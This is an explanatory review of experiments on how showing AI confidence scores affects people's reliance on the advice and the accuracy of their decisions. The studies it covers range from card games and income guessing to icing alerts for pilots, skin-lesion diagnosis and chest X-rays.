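Some evidence suggests that alignment matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans who had a machine's help in dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. Recognising cities was the only task where the scores came close to alignment, and the only one where people with help discriminated better than the machine alone. But the four tasks can differ in many other ways, and the gap between people and the machine didn't grow with the misalignment. The scores were much more misaligned for incomes than for paintings, yet people with help nearly equalled the machine on incomes (79.9% against 80.0%) and fell well short of it on paintings (82.0% against 86.7%).

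For *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, estimated the probability that a card drawn from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the machine's probability and could change their guess. For three groups of about 100 players, the machine was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. The largest violation of alignment was 20 percentage points in the worst-aligned group and 6 and 10 points in the other two.

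When a player's first guess was the less likely colour, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it than those in the worst-aligned group. But they also saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group provides a fairer test because its players saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group. For this group, the researchers recalibrated the scores separately for each level of player confidence, using data from 302 other players. Recalibration reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12 and improved the final guesses by about two points, though the evidence for that gain was strong only in rounds where the first guess was already the better one.

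The theorem doesn't explain the 15 points either. Even in the worst-aligned group, a player who followed the best sensible rule would have lost almost nothing. Alignment may instead have helped by making a good rule easier to find. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) analyse this possibility mathematically in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. The card game has four levels of personal confidence and 12 machine scores, which makes 48 combinations. Without alignment, a player may have to learn the right choice for each combination separately, and a game of 24 rounds can't cover more than half of them. Alignment reduces the task to finding four switch points, one for each level of the player's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the number of machine scores then no longer limits how quickly an ideal learner can improve, but the proof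 doesn't show whether people learn this way.

### Changing the number to suit the reader

Multicalibration adjusts a score to the person but keeps it calibrated. In 2022 Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou proposed dropping that requirement in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They trained a model on thousands of people's reactions to advice to predict how someone's answer would change at each displayed level of confidence, then looked for the display that would lead to the best final answers. That display exaggerated the machine's confidence, even when the original scores were well calibrated. In tests with hundreds of people on images, text and tables of data, the exaggerated scores led to more accurate and more confident final answers.

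The formula for combining odds suggests why this can work. Suppose the person who is 70% sure of A gives the machine's evidence half the weight it should have, by taking the square root of its odds. The machine's 80% for B then counts as odds of 2 instead of 4. The combined probability of B comes to 46%, so the person wrongly stays with A. If the screen shows 94% instead, the odds are about 16, the square root is about 4, and the person arrives at the correct 63%.

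The obvious objection to displaying 94% is that the machine isn't right that often. A user who takes the number at face value will become 87% sure of B, so one exaggerated display can't suit both people who discount advice and people who don't. Other people may also see the number. A colleague who reads "94%" in a patient's file, or a judge who reads it in a warrant application, can't know that a designer chose it for its effect on somebody else. Telling users about the change would be honest, but it might undo the benefit, because someone who knows that 94% stands for 80% can go back to discounting the 80%.

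### When people take the advice

People seem to compare the machine's confidence with their own. Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues published a cognitive model of this in 2022. It estimates how much people rely on a machine even when they see its advice from the start and never record an answer of their own. According to *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), that work found that people are more likely to take advice when the machine's confidence is high and their own is low.

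In one experiment, 135 people sorted 192 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". Participants first answered alone and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then saw the machine's advice and could change their answer. The more confident they had been, the less often they switched. Switching less when confident is sensible, but it helps only people whose confidence is justified.

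Some participants saw only the machine's top answer, while others saw its confidence in all 16 categories as shades of green. The shading lowered the odds that participants would switch answers by 30% with the most accurate of three machines, but raised those odds by 56% with the least accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that low confidence scores from the best machine gave confident people a reason to keep their own answers, while the worst machine's poorly calibrated scores may have misled people. The shading also showed the machine's second- and third-ranked answers, so confidence alone may not account for these differences.

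### Learning what a score is worth

People can work out what a machine's confidence scores mean without being told, if they find out whether its answers were right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people do this. Each of 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched moving dots for one second, saw a machine's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim, judged whether the claim was right, and then learned the correct answer. The numbers of dots were equal, so only the confidence score could help. The machine was right half the time.

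| Machine's scores | Participants correct, trials 1–10 | Participants correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Within a few minutes, participants corrected for scores that were too high or too low, but reversed scores were much harder to correct for. In the group given reversed scores, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. By the end, participants in this group mostly ignored the score instead of inverting it.

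Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the machine shows confidence *c*, the person believes it is right with probability *v*, where

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

The number *b* is general trust in the machine, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to its score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. After each trial, the person compares *v* with what happened (1 if the machine was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the error.

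On average, participants started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so they treated a score of 50% as 65% and a score of 90% as 89%. If such a person sees the machine give a wrong answer with a score of 90%, and learns at the average rates of the group whose scores were too high, they will treat the next 90% as about 82% and the next 50% as about 55%. A right answer would have raised their belief about 90% only to 92%, because a confident success is less surprising than a confident error.

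The model matched 75% of participants' decisions. But the task was easier than most real ones, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time. Even the "standard" scores were far from calibrated. Under the experiment's settings, the machine was right about 96% of the time when it showed 60%, so participants mainly had to find a cut-off. They also had no evidence of their own to weigh against the score, and they found out immediately whether they were right. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was cancer, and may never find out for patients she sent home.

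### Trust after confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how long the damage from confident errors lasts. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a machine's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. For one group, the machine answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with confidence scores of 70% to 100%, then returned to normal for the remaining 45.

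Participants who saw the errors bet about five cents on average, compared with seven cents in a group that never saw them, and 78% of their judgements were correct, compared with 89%. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents. Seeing five correct answers with very low confidence scores lowered earnings nearly as much, to 4.2 cents, but reduced bets less.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After nine errors, participants earned only 2.9 cents per question. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors were again judging the answers about as well as people who had seen none (90% against 92% correct), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8).

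Distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions or only in trivia, participants bet about 0.9 cents less on questions of that type and 0.5 cents less on the other type. A doctor who sees a hospital program make confident mistakes about fractures could therefore trust it less on pneumonia, where it may work well.

The game probably exaggerates the effect. Dhuliawala and colleagues set the machine's normal scores, which they call calibrated, so that every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The five errors therefore broke a completely reliable rule, whereas users of real software would expect some mistakes at 80%. The game also took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether distrust lasts for weeks. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how miscalibration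 affects users over time. The game is still a warning about exaggerated scores, because a machine that shows 94% when it is right 80% of the time will make many confident errors.

### The pull on self-confidence

It is harder for people to weigh their own confidence against a machine's if the machine's confidence influences theirs. In a 2025 experiment, Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the machine's, and that the change persisted after they stopped using the machine. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), this made calibration worse for the majority, who were already overconfident. Li and colleagues also found that people's confidence shifted less when they learned straight away whether their decisions were correct.

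The 2026 study used the same effect to improve people's calibration. Its 300 participants, all novices, judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a type of immature cell that can indicate cancer. They practised on 100 pictures with the correct answers, then on 100 more with predictions from a program that was about 94% accurate. One group saw the program's original scores, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated scores, most of which were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, and a third saw only the program's yes-or-no answers. Participants then judged new pictures on their own.

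Participants were badly overconfident at the start. When they put the chance of an immature cell at 90%, the real chance was only about 68%, according to the curve the researchers fitted to the first group's answers. Overconfidence of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose someone is 90% sure of A and an independent machine gives B an 80% chance. Taken at face value, the two estimates together make B only 31% likely, so the person keeps A. If the person's 90% should really be 68%, B is 65% likely and the person should switch.

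Only the group that saw the cautious scores became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points, and by the end, when its members said they were 90% sure, they were right about 77% of the time. The recalibrated scores, which described the program more accurately, produced no improvement. But the cautious scores did not help participants tell the two kinds of cell apart. Participants became less certain in general but did not learn which pictures deserved more doubt. The final test took place in the same session of about an hour, so the improvement may not last.

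Vodrahalli and colleagues' results favour making scores more extreme to improve the answers people give with the machine's help, while this experiment favours making them more cautious to improve the judgement people later use without it. The 2026 study says its result doesn't justify secretly changing a machine's scores. It calls for keeping the calibrated probability available to users and labelling any altered number as altered.

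## Experiments on whether confidence scores improve decisions

Showing people a machine's confidence score may change when they follow its advice without making their decisions more accurate. An experiment therefore has to measure people's reliance on the advice separately from the accuracy of their decisions. It also needs a comparison group that sees the same advice without a confidence score, because advice alone can improve decisions. Many of the best-known experiments lack such a group.

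### How reliance affects accuracy

Suppose a person answers a question, sees the machine's answer, and then chooses between the two. The choice matters only when exactly one of them is right. The share of final answers that are correct is

accuracy = B + M × s + P × (1 − t)

*B* is the share of cases in which both the person and the machine are right, *M* is the share in which only the machine is right, and *P* is the share in which only the person is right. The person takes the machine's answer in a fraction *s* of the *M* cases and a fraction *t* of the *P* cases.

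A good confidence score raises *s*, lowers *t*, or does both. If it just makes people switch to the machine more often, regardless of who is right, *s* and *t* rise by the same amount. Accuracy then rises by that amount times M − P, the machine's accuracy minus the person's. When the machine is right 75% of the time and the person 65%, switching 10 percentage points more often adds one percentage point of accuracy (0.1 × 10). When the two are equally accurate, it adds nothing. An experiment can easily detect a 10-point change in switching but miss a one-point change in accuracy.

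### Two experiments on guessing incomes

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people online to judge whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases they judged 40 more, gaining five cents for each correct final answer and losing two cents for each wrong one. For each case, they first answered alone, then chose between their own answer and the machine's, and finally learned the correct answer. Half of them saw the machine's confidence score.

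Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the machine 75%. The machine's usual accuracy was about 84%, but the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels to include plenty of doubtful ones.

Participants who did not see the confidence score switched to the machine about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it switched more often when it was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. This was true even for participants who had to hand a case over without seeing the machine's answer. Yet the score did not make the final answers more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the joint accuracy in this experiment as 73%, two points below that of the machine alone.

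Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that participants, like Ben in the earlier example, struggled with the same cases as the machine. When the machine was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change. When it was unsure, it was still more accurate than they were on average, so the average participant would have done best by following it every time.

The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage over the machine by training it without marital status and telling them so. This made no difference to how much they relied on it, and the machine's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%. The experiment was also small, with 36 people who saw the score and 36 who did not, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

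In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 272 people, using more recent data from California and a cut-off of $80,000. The machine was right in 80% of cases. Each group had about 50 people. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No machine advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
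| Advice, and a statement that the machine is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Advice with a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Advice with the machine's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Behzad and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for confidence scores than most, because one group saw the advice without the scores. People who saw the scores were right 3.5 percentage points more often than that group and 2.5 points more often than the machine. But the researchers tested each group's accuracy for statistical significance only against that of people with no advice. By a rough calculation from their published figures, the 3.5-point difference falls just short of significance.

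The scores also did some harm. The machine was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers chose these eight so that its confidence was misleadingly high in four of them. Compared with people who saw only the advice, those who also saw the score were more likely to follow it in these four cases (a higher *t* in the formula) and less likely to follow it in the other four (a lower *t*).

The two experiments probably had different results because participants in the second were almost as accurate as the machine. They were only two points behind it, compared with ten in the first experiment, so they could gain more by deciding the doubtful cases themselves.

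### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that people and machines did about equally well. Each participant did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. The machine was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned the right answer after every item.

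People who judged the beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time. With the machine's advice and its confidence score, they were right 89% of the time. On all three tasks, people who had both the advice and the score were more accurate than either people or the machine alone. Compared with people alone, their accuracy was 2% higher on book reviews and 20% higher on law-school questions.

People could have achieved the result for beer reviews by accepting the machine's answer whenever its confidence was above about 89% and judging the other reviews alone. The machine was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above that level and 18 of the 25 below it. With the usual accuracy of 82% on the reviews they judged alone, people following this rule would get about 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%. By the same calculation, accuracy on book reviews should have risen by about five points, but it rose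 by only about two. One reason may be that few book reviews were hard for people and easy for the machine.

It is less clear how many people used such a rule. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the advice, and only 90 mentioned confidence. Of these, 24 described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%. One, using the machine's nickname, wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it". Others used the advice as a starting point or to check an answer they had already chosen, which they could have done without a score.

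The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the advice, because participants saw either both or neither. It was designed to test whether adding explanations improves decisions more than showing confidence alone, and it found that it did not. Highlighted words or short arguments tended to make people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

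### Believing the machine and following it

A confidence score can change what people believe about a machine without changing what they do. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) measured trust in four ways: how accurate people believed the machine to be, how much they said they trusted it, how often they agreed with it, and how often they switched to its answer. The machine's confidence explained about 11% of the variation in believed accuracy but no more than 0.5% of the variation in agreement or switching, and neither of the latter two effects was statistically significant. Telling people the machine's overall accuracy had a small but significant effect on all four measures.

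Behzad and colleagues cite this work as evidence that confidence affects people's willingness to follow a machine, but the figures for agreement and switching barely support that reading. Another experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), also found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers when working on questions with AI partners. People made appropriate switches more often when the machine's explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question.

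Confidence scores may also affect how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the machine's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. This difference is reasonable if the machine is more accurate when it is more certain, but it means that people's confidence in their decisions is poor evidence that a display has helped them.

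### The 20% gain on logic puzzles

In an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle they gave an answer, saw the machine's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Fregosi and colleagues report a gain of about 20%, which is the difference in percentage points between the accuracy of first and final answers on eight of the puzzles. This figure is far larger than any in the income experiments, but it doesn't measure the same thing, because the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice without a label.

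The researchers call the eight puzzles calibrated because the machine was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They call seven others miscalibrated because the machine was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The gain on those seven was only 2 points. The remaining five had the confidence label "medium".

A single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated in the usual sense, so the experiment actually compared accurate labels ("high" on a right answer or "low" on a wrong one) with misleading ones. All participants saw both kinds from the same machine. The "high" and "low" labels were accurate eight times and misleading seven times, so overall they were almost useless as a guide. The result therefore does not show that recalibrating a machine would improve decisions by 20 points.

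The puzzles also left more room for improvement than the income task. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of them, little better than the 20% they would get by guessing, while the machine solved 50%. Switching to the machine's answer 10 percentage points more often would therefore raise accuracy by 2.4 points under the formula above, even if people switched indiscriminately. Seeing the right answer may also help more with a logic puzzle than with estimating a stranger's income, because a proposed solution to a puzzle is often easier to check than to find.

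All participants solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the eight "calibrated" puzzles may also have been harder or easier than the other seven. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The experiment provides good evidence that a misleading label affects people. Participants were more likely to give up a correct answer when the machine's advice was wrong but labelled high confidence, and to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right but labelled low confidence. They also rated advice as more useful when the label showed high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it showed low confidence (1.87). Whether the label was misleading made much less difference to these ratings (2.09 when it was, 2.21 when it was not).

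### Forecasts of icy roads

Some of the clearest evidence for showing probabilities comes from weather forecasts. In three experiments that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company. For each night, they decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw a measure of its uncertainty, such as the chance of freezing.

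People who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall. They salted the roads more often when it was worth doing and wasted salt less often. They also trusted the forecast more. When forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only temperatures became reluctant to act on them, but this effect was weaker among those who saw the uncertainty.

The chance of freezing has a clear meaning, and a road crew can use it directly to decide whether to salt. Suppose salt costs $1,000 and the penalty for icy roads is $6,000. Salting is worth it when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. A forecast low of 34°F (1°C) doesn't show whether the chance is 5% or 40%, and a forecaster who predicts "no ice" hides a risk that may be worth paying to avoid.

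Participants in these experiments also had no forecast of their own, so they only had to decide how much risk to accept. A doctor who reads a score beside an X-ray must also judge whether she knows better than the machine, so the benefit in the road experiments may not carry over to her.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of shifting all of a machine's confidence scores up or down. This is an earlier version of the study of miscalibrated confidence mentioned at the start. Participants had to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw the machine's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The machine was right 70% of the time in every group,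 but its average confidence was set at 60%, 70% or 80%.

The first experiment had 126 participants, who practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more without learning whether they were right. During practice in the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 participants whether the machine was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them which answers were right.

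| Machine's average confidence | Advice adopted, no support | Gain in accuracy, no support | Advice adopted, with support | Gain in accuracy, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without support, only about a quarter of the people shown miscalibrated scores noticed the miscalibration. They trusted the machine as much as people shown calibrated scores did. A ten-point shift in the scores lowered their accuracy by about five points.

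The two kinds of miscalibration led to different errors. With inflated scores, participants accepted wrong advice more often (41% instead of 28%) but did not accept right advice more often. With scores that were too low, they rejected right advice more often but did not reject wrong advice more often. One explanation is that someone who is 65% sure of their own answer would accept the machine's advice when it shows 80% confidence and overrule it when it shows 60%.

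With support, about three quarters of participants recognised the problem, but their decisions were not significantly better. The group with the overconfident machine adopted 46% of the advice, down from 70%, compared with 59% in the group with calibrated scores. They accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. They also trusted the machine's answers less, although it was as accurate as before. Only the inflated scores needed correcting, but many participants seem to have dismissed the advice as well.

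The researchers' description of the problem may have contributed, because their example was a machine that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was ten. Everyone with support received both the description and the correct answers, so the experiment can't show which of the two had an effect. Ten practice photographs may also have been too few. In the moving-dots game by Li and Steyvers, people learned to correct for inflated scores, but they were still close to guessing in the first ten rounds.

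*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* also found a benefit from calibration. Its 130 participants monitored a machine that sorted images. They did better when the machine's confidence roughly matched its accuracy than when its confidence was high regardless of its accuracy.

A calibrated score may not be the best one to show. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when researchers adjusted calibrated scores using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. This result fits Vodrahalli and colleagues' earlier finding that exaggerated scores can help people who discount advice, and it is open to the same objection.

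### Confident accusations of lying

People may also resist a machine's confident advice because they dislike its conclusion. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. A supposed lie-detection program rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants then rated it on the same scale. The program was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

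When the program classified an account as a lie, participants rated it on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the program did. They rated accounts it classified as true only 5 points closer to the lying end. For accounts classified as lies, the difference grew with the program's confidence, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to highly confident predictions.

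People seem to have been especially reluctant to accept confident accusations, but the study's measure exaggerates this reluctance. Someone who answers −25 after the program answers −45 agrees that the account is a lie, but still counts as deviating by 20 points. Someone who ignored the program and always chose 0 would deviate by 5 points from a hesitant accusation of −5 but by 45 from a confident one of −45, without objecting to confidence. Such a habit can't fully explain the result, because it would have the same effect when the program called an account true, and there the size of the deviation hardly changed with confidence.

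Because of this reluctance, people did worse than the program when it was accurate. Its scores had a discrimination of 90%, while the judgements of people who used it had only 76%. With the poor program, people reached 57% and the program alone 54%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People are generally little better than chance at detecting lies, but those who thought they were better at it than the program tended to deviate more from its advice.

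Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and worry about accusing someone falsely. If so, some of the reluctance may be reasonable, because a person who thinks a false accusation is much worse than a missed lie should demand strong evidence before accusing anyone. However, the participants had no money at stake and didn't know what would happen to anyone they accused. Since everyone saw the program's confidence, the experiment also can't show whether people would have done better or worse without it.

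### The 2024 meta-analysis

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

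Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that did not. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and machine accuracy, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of a few points. Comparing groups within one experiment, as Behzad and colleagues did, is a better test of the display's effect.

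The starting accuracy of the person and the machine also helps explain the results of individual experiments. The table includes four whose scores were at least roughly calibrated.

| Experiment | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with advice and confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, incomes | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Li and colleagues, cities | 65% | 70% | about 77% |
| Behzad and colleagues, incomes | 78% | 80% | 82.5% |
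| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |

(The 77% is the 65% that people achieved alone plus the 11.9-point gain in the group with calibrated scores and no support.)

People who saw a confidence score did better than the machine in the three experiments where their accuracy without help was within five points of the machine's, and worse in the one where it was ten points lower. Four experiments are too few to establish a rule, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain, since the gain on book reviews was small. As with Anna and Ben, it also matters whether the person or the machine is more accurate when the machine is unsure.

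Feedback does not explain why these four experiments had different results. Zhang and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case and found no gain from the score, while Li and colleagues' participants improved across 30 photographs without feedback. Feedback should matter more when the scores are misleading, because users then have to learn how far to trust them. The participants who saw inflated scores and got no feedback mostly believed the scores.

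## Evidence from pilots, clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments above were online volunteers who guessed incomes or sorted reviews for a few cents per answer. Professionals have training and experience, and their mistakes can harm someone, so they may use a confidence score more carefully. Or they may ignore it because they trust their own judgement.

Some studies of pilots and of people responding to alarms isolated, or nearly isolated, the effect of the confidence display. Most clinical studies compared clinicians with and without AI, so a gain or loss in performance may have little to do with the confidence score.

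### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice can cause an aircraft's wings or tail to stall. The pilot should lower the nose and add power in a wing stall, but pull the nose up and usually reduce power in a tail stall. The wrong response makes the stall worse. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) described a planned system that would estimate how ice was changing an aircraft's performance and control and pass this on to the crew.

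McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty flight instructors flew with it in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its current confidence and how that confidence had changed. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their response when it wasn't working. They also judged the aid's accuracy better.

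All the pilots had the same aid, so this is good evidence that the confidence display itself helped, although each group had only 15 pilots. The task also suited such a display, because a pilot can feel within seconds whether the aircraft is recovering and can still change the response when the aid's confidence drops. Radiologists rarely get a chance to reconsider so soon after signing a report.

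### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, and if the event it warns of is rare, most alarms are false. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) describes how some operators respond by ignoring the alarms, which is dangerous, while others check every one, which takes time from their other work.

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable the event is. Suppose a factory alarm goes off 100 times a month and 30 of the alarms are real. A likelihood alarm might show 25 of them in red, of which 20 are real, and 75 in amber, of which 10 are real. The operator can respond to red at once and check amber when there is time. But an operator who ignores amber will miss 10 of the 30 real events.

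In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues had people steer a marker on a screen while watching a set of numbers for signs of a problem. A monitoring program used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a problem was. The researchers found that these alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with on/off alarms while people also did another task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, responded to more of its alarms and did better at both tasks. Some participants could also check the raw data behind an alarm. Checking improved their responses to alarms with both systems, but it made them worse at the other task only when the alarms were on/off. People did best when they had graded alarms and could check the data.

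Graded alarms don't always help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching for other aircraft that might come too close. A three-level alert was no better than a two-level one. The benefit may depend on how many alarms fall into each level and how much effort it takes to check one. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey studied both factors in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. If 98 of the 100 factory alarms were amber, for example, the operator would be almost as badly off as with an on/off alarm.

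### Four displays for skin lesions

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of displays of machine advice in medicine. It recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology trainees and 38 general practitioners. Participants sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. For each image, they first answered alone, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered again.

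| Support | Average time spent | Did accuracy improve? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Yes, from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| The machine's probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the machine | 16.5 seconds | No |
| How often 511 other people had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Yes |

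The probability of malignancy did not help doctors identify the type of lesion, because a figure such as "84% malignant" does not distinguish melanoma from other skin cancers. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that it may be more useful for deciding whether to do a biopsy.

The seven probabilities also showed which diagnosis the machine rated most likely, and the single number did not. Nobody in the study saw that diagnosis without the probabilities, so the study can't establish whether seven probabilities are a better confidence display than one. The machine's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was 77.7% on the standard test images, so people could have reached about 77% by copying its top diagnosis and ignoring the numbers.

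The numbers may still have influenced people somewhat. People were more likely to change their diagnosis when the machine gave its first choice a much higher probability than it gave their diagnosis. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the machine's first choice, the machine had usually ranked it second or third. These patterns are weaker evidence than a comparison with a separate group, because images with one clearly most probable diagnosis may also be easier for people to reconsider correctly.

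The least experienced participants changed 26% of their diagnoses, compared with about 15% among the experts. Experts gained about 13 percentage points when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident. These figures are rough, because Tschandl and colleagues judged confidence by how quickly people answered, and the group with more than ten years' experience had only 15 members.

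The researchers also tested misleading advice with 155 of the participants. Whenever the machine favoured the correct diagnosis, they swapped its probability with that of a random wrong one. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with normal advice but fell by 6.3 with the altered advice. People at every level of experience were vulnerable. The wrong diagnosis looked as certain as the right one would have, and nothing on the display indicated the error.

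A small study with real patients found little benefit from scores. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), dermatologists judged 61 lesions that laboratory tests later diagnosed. They recognised five of the six melanomas as suspicious both before and after learning the scores of several AI systems, but their false alarms rose from four to seven. Most of the dermatologists had less than two years' experience, and six melanomas are too few to show whether the scores could prevent missed cancers.

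### Radiologists who saw AI probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, an AI program's probabilities for various conditions, or both. For each condition, they gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

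The program distinguished positive from negative cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, although it used only the image. The researchers had explained how it worked and shown each radiologist 50 examples of its output. With the program's advice, the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the program's shrank by 18%. The advice did not make them more accurate on average, whereas the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

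The average effect combined gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI helped when it gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the scale. Radiologists who were unsure without the AI did better with it, but those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition did worse.

The advice in this study was itself a probability, so Agarwal and colleagues could not compare the same advice with and without a score. Their results therefore apply to AI assistance as a whole. They measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. The main findings held when they defined the correct answer in other ways.

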